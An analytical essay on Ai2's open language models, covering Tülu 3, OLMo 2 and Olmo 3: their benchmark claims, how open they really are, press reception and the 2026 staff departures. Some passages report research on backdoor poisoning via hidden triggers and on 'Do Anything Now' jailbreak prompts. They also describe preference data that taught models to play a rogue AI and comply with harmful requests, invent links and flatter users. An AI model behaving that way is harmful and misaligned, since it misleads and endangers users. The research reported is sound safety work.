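Calling Tülu 3 "on par" with GPT-4o is fair, since each won five of the ten tests, although GPT-4o was far ahead on chat quality. With safety included, GPT-4o averaged 81.6 and Tülu 3 80.7.

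Tülu 3's lead over DeepSeek V3 is smaller than Ai2 reported. Lambert and colleagues give DeepSeek's average with safety as 75.9, which the press repeated, but the ten scores in their table average 78.3. Either the reported average or the safety score must be wrong. Without safety, Tülu 3 leads by one point.

Most of the 405B model's strength came from Llama. Meta's own version averaged 79.0 with safety tests included, only 1.7 points below Tülu 3, and most of that difference came from AlpacaEval 2. The base model also made a large difference in an experiment with smaller models. After supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4.

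### Llama's hidden data and GPT-4o's answers

All three sizes of Tülu 3 therefore combine fully open post-training with an open-weight base model. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses the openness of AI models, records that nothing is known about the pre-training data of the Llama base. This undercuts Lebrecht's suggestion that Tülu 3 would suit companies that need to trace their data, because they could trace only the post-training data.

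Hajishirzi nevertheless said of the 405B release, "We don't leverage any closed datasets," according to VentureBeat's *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model that bests DeepSeek v3*. Ai2 published all the examples it used in post-training, so the claim is true of that stage if "closed" means unpublished. But it is false for the model as a whole, which got most of its knowledge from Meta's undisclosed data.

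Closed models also generated much of the published data. GPT-4o generated about 250,000 of the mathematics and instruction-following examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated solutions to 35,000 Python problems. Another 100,000 examples came from conversations with GPT-4 in WildChat. These make up about 41% of the fine-tuning examples, but the share is higher because GPT-4o also generated answers for some of the safety data. Ai2 had barred closed vision models from writing captions for Molmo, but it set no such limit for this data.

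Ai2 could have avoided some of this dependence with little loss in score. In a test of different judges for preference tuning, the average score was 57.3 with GPT-4o and 57.2 with the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Ai2 chose GPT-4o because it was easier, cheaper and faster to use. The paper reports no similar test of replacing GPT-4o for writing answers.

### OLMo 2, a base that Ai2 trained itself

In November 2024, Lebrecht said that a version of OLMo with Tülu post-training would be "a fast follow" and that early results were "really good". The 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 came out later that month, and the 32B version on 13 March 2025. All three are fully open, with thousands of checkpoints. Lebrecht has made no known public statement about the finished OLMo 2 models or Tülu 3 405B.

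*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training before post-training. The models first trained on a collection of 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of it from the web, and the 13B and 32B models repeated part of it. They then trained on a smaller selection of higher-quality web pages, academic papers and synthetic math problems. Ai2 ran this second stage three times for each model, using the same data in different orders, and once more on a larger sample for the 13B and 32B models. It then averaged the resulting weights for each model. In total, the 7B model trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, the 13B on 5.6 trillion and the 32B on 6.6 trillion.

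Much of the team's work went into preventing sudden jumps in error, which can ruin a large training run. The team found that documents with long stretches of repeated text often caused the jumps, so it filtered out those documents. It also changed how it set the initial weights, which removed the jumps in an experiment designed to provoke them. Other developers can use such findings without using OLMo.

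The pre-trained 7B model averaged 62.9 on ten tests, up from 38.3 for the first OLMo-7B. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.8 and took about four times as much computation to train. Some of the improvement over the first OLMo-7B came from including practice questions from GSM8K in the second stage of training. The score on GSM8K rose from 9.2 to 67.5.

Ai2's announcement *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) put the cost of training the largest model at a third of that of Qwen2.5-32B. A standard estimate of the computing needed is six operations per parameter per token. This gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations for OLMo 2 32B (6 × 32 billion × 6.6 trillion), 37% as many as the 3.5 × 10²⁴ for Qwen. The Qwen figure assumes 18 trillion tokens, the maximum that Alibaba has stated, so the real saving may be smaller. At the training speed Ai2 reported, the 32B model still needed about a million GPU-hours, some 140 times as many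 as the final runs for Tülu 3 70B.

Ai2 then applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2 with small changes. It took answers for the preference data only from models with permissive licences, but the fine-tuning examples were still a filtered version of the Tülu 3 mixture. The chat versions of OLMo 2 were therefore trained partly on text generated by closed models.

### Did OLMo 2 32B outperform GPT-4o mini?

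Ai2 said that the 32B version beat both GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of academic benchmarks, which no earlier fully open model had done. The table gives the scores that Walsh and colleagues report for the post-trained models, with an extra row that leaves out DROP, a reading test.

| Benchmark | OLMo 2 32B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
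| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.8 | 49.7 | 38.7 | 39.1 | 63.4 |
| BigBenchHard | 70.6 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| DROP | 78.0 | 36.3 | 70.2 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 83.0 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| IFEval | 85.6 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| MATH | 49.7 | 67.9 | 41.2 | 77.9 | 76.2 |
| MMLU | 77.3 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| Safety | 85.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 | 82.4 | 69.1 |
| PopQA | 37.5 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 26.1 | 30.9 |
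| TruthfulQA | 73.2 | 64.8 | 62.9 | 70.6 | 63.9 |
| Average | 68.8 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 68.1 | 71.3 |
| Average without DROP | 67.8 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 70.3 | 71.5 |

The claim about GPT-3.5 Turbo is sound, though OLMo 2 13B had already passed it with an average of 63.5. The claim about GPT-4o mini depends on DROP. Ai2 acknowledged in the announcement that formatting issues had caused "major drops" for GPT-4o mini and Qwen on tests such as DROP. Without that test, GPT-4o mini is ahead by 1.2 points. Its scores on BigBenchHard and TruthfulQA are the statistical estimates from the Tülu 3 paper, and if those two tests are also excluded, it leads by 70.0 to 66.6. The ten tests also omit the two coding tests in the Tülu 3 suite, on which GPT-4o mini had scored 90.4 and 87.0. The evidence shows that OLMo 2 32B was close to GPT-4o mini on many tasks and well behind in mathematics, but not that it was the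 better model.

Both closed models were at least eight months older than OLMo 2 32B. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo dated from January 2024 and GPT-4o mini from July 2024. In Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, Lambert called the 32B a "GPT-4 class model" but specified that he meant the original GPT-4, for which the OLMo 2 paper gives no scores. When Olmo 3 came out, he wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models had to do more than replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

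Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, averaged higher than OLMo 2 32B with or without DROP, because of large leads in mathematics, reasoning and chat. Qwen2.5-32B averaged slightly lower than OLMo after post-training, but only because of DROP. Before post-training, both rivals scored higher than OLMo, with Qwen at 74.9, Gemma at 74.7 and OLMo at 73.3. Qwen was better at exam questions and mathematics, while OLMo was better at recalling facts. Training both rivals took more computing power, which probably explains part of the difference. Better data may explain some of the rest, but neither developer has released its training data.

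### Reactions outside Ai2

Most press coverage of Tülu 3 was favorable and adopted Ai2's framing. A TechCrunch headline, which Ai2 quoted in its December newsletter, said that it "lets anyone play the AI post-training game". The 405B version drew comparisons with DeepSeek, and Ai2 encouraged them. Ai2 presented the model as proof that the United States could produce competitive open-source AI without big technology companies, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI challenges DeepSeek on key benchmarks with big new*, even though the model was built on Meta's Llama.

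Analysts praised the openness but doubted businesses would notice. Mark Beccue of Enterprise Strategy Group said in TechTarget's *Ai2's new model more open than DeepSeek* that Ai2 had been candid about the cost. Andy Thurai of Constellation Research said Ai2 had little traction with companies and that its publicity was "very low-key". Ai2 was unsure what people would use such a large model for, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2’s Tulu 3 405B Pushes Open-Weight AI Forward, Challenging DeepSeek, OpenAI Models* (2025).

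OLMo 2 32B was small enough to run on a home computer. In *mlx-community/OLMo-2-0325-32B-Instruct-4bit* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison described running a compressed, 17-gigabyte copy on his Mac and gave instructions for doing the same. He reported the model's win over GPT-4o mini as a claim. The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs* less carefully described the model as comparable to "leading commercial systems", although GPT-4o mini was not one of them.

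Members of the Open Source Initiative's forum discussed whether the models met the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. One member suggested in the post *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model* that Tülu 3 405B did, which is hard to reconcile with its being built on Llama, whose training data is undisclosed. The case for OLMo 2 32B was much stronger, and the member who opened the thread *OLMo 2 32B* thought it complied. Another member replied that they did not trust Ai2 and accused it of "deceptive marketing" for using the term "open source".

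## Wider access, Olmo 3 and Lebrecht's departure, April 2025 to December 2026

In 2025 Ai2 began offering its models through cloud companies, so customers no longer had to run them on their own machines. On 8 April it announced a partnership with Google Cloud, which would add OLMo, Molmo and Tülu to its catalogue of models. Google would also provide OLMo 2 32B through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running elsewhere. The press release (Google Cloud, 2025) lists Lebrecht as Ai2's contact, and its quotations are from Farhadi and Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public-sector business.

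Dahut explained the demand by saying that many government customers were wary of models whose training data they could not see (Kahn, 2025, *Google Cloud moves deeper into open source AI with Ai2 partnership*). They worried, among other things, about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to make the model misbehave. Customers can look for such text when the data is public.

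Poisoned documents would be hard to find. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, cites Anthropic research in which 250 of them were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a large model. The training collection for Olmo 3, Ai2's next model, has about 1.26 billion documents, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, so 250 would be one in five million. Customers also could not check all the training data behind the partnership's models, because Tülu 3 and the largest Molmo start from Meta's and Alibaba's models, whose pre-training data is private.

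Cirrascale, which rents out computing for AI, began offering all three model families through its API on 7 July 2025. Lebrecht said in the press release (Cirrascale, 2025) that people had been asking for API access since the first launch, and that Ai2's fully open models had "already changed the way the AI community thinks about language models".

She made no claim about performance, but Cirrascale did in its own text of the release, where it repeated Ai2's comparison of Tülu 3 405B with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 and said that Molmo outperforms proprietary models "at a fraction of the size". Cirrascale also credited Molmo with speech capabilities, although the model took in only images and text. The mistake may have arisen because the people who described Molmo's training images did so aloud. Cirrascale also called itself the first to offer commercial access to the models, which is right only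 if Google had not yet started the API service it promised in April.

### Evidence for Lebrecht's claim of influence

In March 2026 Farhadi counted more than 33 million downloads of over 300 models and other items, according to GeekWire. By August Ai2 was reporting more than 50 million downloads since spring 2024 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*. Both figures postdate Lebrecht's statement, and they are a poor measure of influence because one automated system can download the same model thousands of times.

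The field's vocabulary is better evidence. Lambert recalled in Interconnects that the Tülu 3 team coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The term caught on, and *Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, uses the abbreviation RLVR without explaining it. Lambert also described visiting a leading university where many graduate students told him they were building on Olmo.

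The evidence is much weaker for businesses. Neither press release names a customer, and Dahut was describing demand for something her company was selling. I think Lebrecht's "AI community" mostly means researchers, and the claim is reasonable for them.

Her claim is harder to defend if it means Ai2 had persuaded large companies to publish their data. In August 2025, a month after the Cirrascale statement, OpenAI released two open-weight models but kept the training data private, saying only that it focused on science, coding and general knowledge. Hajishirzi welcomed the release but said it brought up "the unresolved debate over what constitutes meaningful openness in AI", according to GeekWire. She wanted data, training methods, intermediate checkpoints and evaluations released as well as weights.

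OpenAI had accurately called its models "open-weight". It had also helped safety researchers by not directly training the models' written reasoning, hoping it would remain a usable sign of misuse or deception. Researchers can study this reasoning without the training data, but they can't use it to find out where a behaviour came from, which was the purpose Lebrecht had given for open data in 2024.

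### Olmo 3 and its open-weight rivals

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and an update, Olmo 3.1, on 12 December. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters. The main addition was Olmo 3-Think, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Ai2 pre-trained the models on 5.9 trillion tokens selected from Dolma 3, a collection of about 9.3 trillion. The selection contained more code and mathematics than before.

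In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Ai2 said that the 32-billion-parameter model was "narrowing the gap" to the best open-weight models of its size, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. A month later, Ai2 called it "competitive with Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 Distill" in its newsletter. The first description is more informative because it implies that a gap remained.

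Qwen 3 32B was pre-trained on more tokens, which took about six times as much computation as pre-training an Olmo of the same size. Olmo's shortfall is therefore weak evidence that publishing data makes a model worse, since Ai2 may simply have had less to spend on training.

Olmo 3's rivals were also months old, with DeepSeek's R1 released ten months earlier and Alibaba's Qwen 3 seven months earlier. Lambert had set the standard that fully open models should do more than replicate models from 6 to 12 months before. On performance alone, Olmo 3 did not meet that standard. Lambert later said Ai2 had wanted to release Olmo 3 in June or July but used the extra time to train a bigger model.

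Willison accepted Ai2's description of Olmo 3-Think as the best fully open reasoning model of its size, but pointed out that it had few competitors. He named Stanford's Marin and the Swiss project Apertus. In an informal test, he asked the 32-billion-parameter model to write code to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. It reasoned for almost 15 minutes and produced a drawing that was not recognisable as a pelican. Qwen 3 32B also did badly, though its drawing had a beak.

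In *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Wolfe ranked Olmo 3 among the most comprehensive starting points for open research so far. Ai2 had published the models and data from each stage of training, including the base model and the models after fine-tuning and preference tuning, so researchers could look for the stage at which a behaviour appeared.

### Does open data explain what a model does?

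Lebrecht had argued in her Runtime interview that people need the training data to explain a model's behaviour. Ai2's tool for this, OlmoTrace, searches the training data for passages that match the wording of an answer. Willison tried it by asking Olmo 3 for his biography. The model wrongly said that he had co-founded Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OlmoTrace found documents with the same stock phrases, such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none had anything to do with him, so they did not explain the error.

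In 2026 an outside team from Georgia Tech and other institutions tried a more ambitious method to find out which training documents had taught Olmo 3 to reason about people. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which compares gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which an example would push the model's weights during training. If a document and the correct answer to a test question push the weights in similar directions, the document probably helped the model answer that question.

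Scores for single documents are too noisy to be useful, so the team combined them by category. It sorted the collection by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 categories, and sampled about 5.68 million documents across them, an average of nearly 10,000 per category. It then measured each category's influence on four benchmarks:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA | MMLU social sciences |
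| Science and technology | ARC-Challenge | MMLU STEM |

Olmo's answers on SocialIQA, which asks about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations, depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support, question-and-answer threads and writing about social life. Its answers on the other three benchmarks depended more on explanatory writing such as technical documentation. According to Ai2, even the social science questions had more in common with the natural science questions than with SocialIQA.

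Because similar gradients do not prove that a document caused anything, the team made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents about literature, through further training that undoes their effect. This lowered the model's score on SocialIQA more than unlearning random documents on the same topic did. Matlin and colleagues call this "partial causal validation", which seems right, since the result supports the ranking of documents within a topic but does not show that a model trained from the start without those documents would reason worse about people.

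They also tested two other models with public training data, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. Unlearning the influential documents had selective effects on both, but the categories that mattered differed between the training collections. Lebrecht's argument requires some findings from OLMo to hold for closed models. In these tests, the method worked on other models even though the particular findings did not carry over. Researchers would still need OpenAI's data to learn which categories matter for GPT-4.

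### Tracing bad behaviour to preference data

Goodfire studied preference tuning, in which a model can learn things that nobody intended from the pairs of answers it is trained on. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the company's paper, presents a way to find these unintended lessons before training begins. Goodfire ran the pairs through a model whose internal activity it could already break down into concepts, then looked for the concepts that distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones, since preference tuning should strengthen those. By Goodfire's own measurement, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models went on to learn.

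Most of the case studies used Dolci, Olmo 3's preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Tuning on it improved general performance but made models considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to requests framed as fiction. In one pair, the prompt cast the model as a rogue AI in an imaginary world and asked it to find a drug dealer. The preferred answer played along and the rejected one refused. After Goodfire corrected for such pairs, models kept nearly all of the performance gain without becoming less safe.

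Ai2 had seen something similar in Tülu 3 70B, which refused far fewer "Do Anything Now" prompts after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Goodfire found the same kind of safety loss when it tuned Llama 3 70B on the Tülu 3 data, so the preference pairs are a plausible cause.

Goodfire had tested an earlier method, described in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, on OLMo 2 7B. The method flagged pairs of answers in the training data. Removing these pairs and retraining the model cut one harmful behaviour by 63%. Keeping them but swapping which answer was marked as better cut it by 78%, which suggests that many had been labelled the wrong way round.

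Goodfire found two other problems that it could only partly fix. Tuning on Dolci taught models to give more web links in reply to sensitive questions, and almost all the links were invented. It also taught them to flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire also found an unexpected cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers described the scene in detail, and models became more likely to do so after training.

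Goodfire sells software for this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in favourable results. But it also ran a useful check by adding mentions of goblins to some of the training answers. Goblins then appeared in about half of the resulting model's responses, and Goodfire used its method to identify the cause and remove the effect.

The study is good evidence for publishing post-training data, since Goodfire could read the individual pairs. It is weaker evidence for publishing everything, because most of the experiments tuned Llama models, whose pre-training data is private. The full release did help in the experiments that used Olmo. Leon Bergen, one of the paper's main authors, told Ai2 that his team could change one part of the process and compare the result with an official Olmo checkpoint, so it did not have to guess which part had caused an effect.

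*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) used Olmo 3's public training data to investigate why models favour certain brands. A search of the 260,000 preference pairs for product recommendations found the favoured brand in only three preferred answers and one rejected answer. The data therefore contains almost no direct examples to explain the preference, and a keyword search cannot detect indirect ones. Yet models' tastes do shift during post-training. When asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 picked pesto 5% of the time before post-training, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference tuning.

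Lebrecht was right that open data would make new explanations possible. The Georgia Tech study would have been impossible on a model with private training data. But researchers also needed methods that did not exist when she gave the interview, and they still cannot explain some behaviours.

### The departures to Microsoft

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that Farhadi was stepping down, and Lebrecht left too. Bill Hilf, who chairs the institute's board, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had discussed the change for about six months and that Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models. Hilf said the cost of doing this openly was "extraordinary" and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donated money.

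Openness worsens the problem of scale that Hilf described. Companies can recover some of what they spend on training models by selling access, but Ai2 gives its models away. Its largest grant for open models, from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia, is worth $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. According to GeekWire, for-profit companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

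Later in March, Farhadi, Lebrecht, Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, who had led the work on Molmo, joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. According to GeekWire, Suleyman credited Lebrecht with scaling Ai2's operations and open-source efforts. By May at least ten former Ai2 staff had moved to Microsoft, including Dirk Groeneveld, Luca Soldaini, Pete Walsh and Kyle Lo. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* described the group as including the core of the OLMo effort. Lebrecht has made no known public statement about open models since she left.

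Money may have contributed in a second way. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its annual support for the whole institute with grants for specific proposals, and that they expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund did not confirm this. Its spokesperson said Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy. Hilf said all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

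Ai2 also said its mission had not changed. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, committed the institute to open models, longer-term research, and applied work in science and the environment. In May, Ai2 started using a new computing cluster near Austin, Texas, paid for by the NSF and Nvidia project and managed by Cirrascale, according to GeekWire. Noah Smith, who leads the project, stayed at Ai2. In August, Ai2 announced that Hugging Face would roughly triple Ai2's storage to almost two petabytes, which helps Ai2 release large datasets and many checkpoints.

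The releases continued. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* lists an open web agent in April, a model for controlling robots in June and, in July, a model that predicts how objects will move. In October Ai2 published Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Four more releases followed in the week of 30 November. They included Olmicro, which Wiggers (2026) describes in *Introducing Olmicro* as a set of five fully open language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 released a 4-billion-parameter research agent the next day (*Introducing DR Tulu 2*), and then Molmo 3.

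These are mostly small or specialised models, which fits Hilf's account of what a nonprofit can afford. But Ai2 has probably not given up on large models altogether, judging by Olmo-core 3.

### The gap in 2026

Ai2's models trail the strongest open-weight models, which come from companies with far more computing power, and those models trail the best closed ones. The gap between open-weight and closed models had become small in some areas by July 2026, when Axios reported that leading open-weight models were approaching closed ones in hacking ability. While still at Ai2, Lambert told Turing Post that he did not believe open models would ever catch up. He also thought it was wrong to see the two as competitors in a race.

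Ai2 had the most influence over the second gap, between open-weight and fully open models. Olmo 3 narrowed it for 32-billion-parameter models in November 2025. By June 2026 Lambert thought it was widening again, at least in post-training, and he wrote in his farewell post on Interconnects that fully open recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been". Developers elsewhere were making quick progress with newer techniques, such as training models to carry out long tasks as agents. This is one researcher's judgement and he gave no scores, but he had helped to build the best of those recipes and had little reason to understate them.

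Lambert did not think that this made the work a failure. He saw Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, which lets many researchers study specific questions about training that Ai2 could never answer alone. A model doesn't have to be the best to be useful for that, but it does have to resemble the models people care about. Ai2 said it built Olmicro because researchers had relied for years on Pythia, a set of fully open models from 2023, and language models had since changed too much for Pythia to represent them. Olmo 3 will become outdated in the same way if open recipes keep falling behind.
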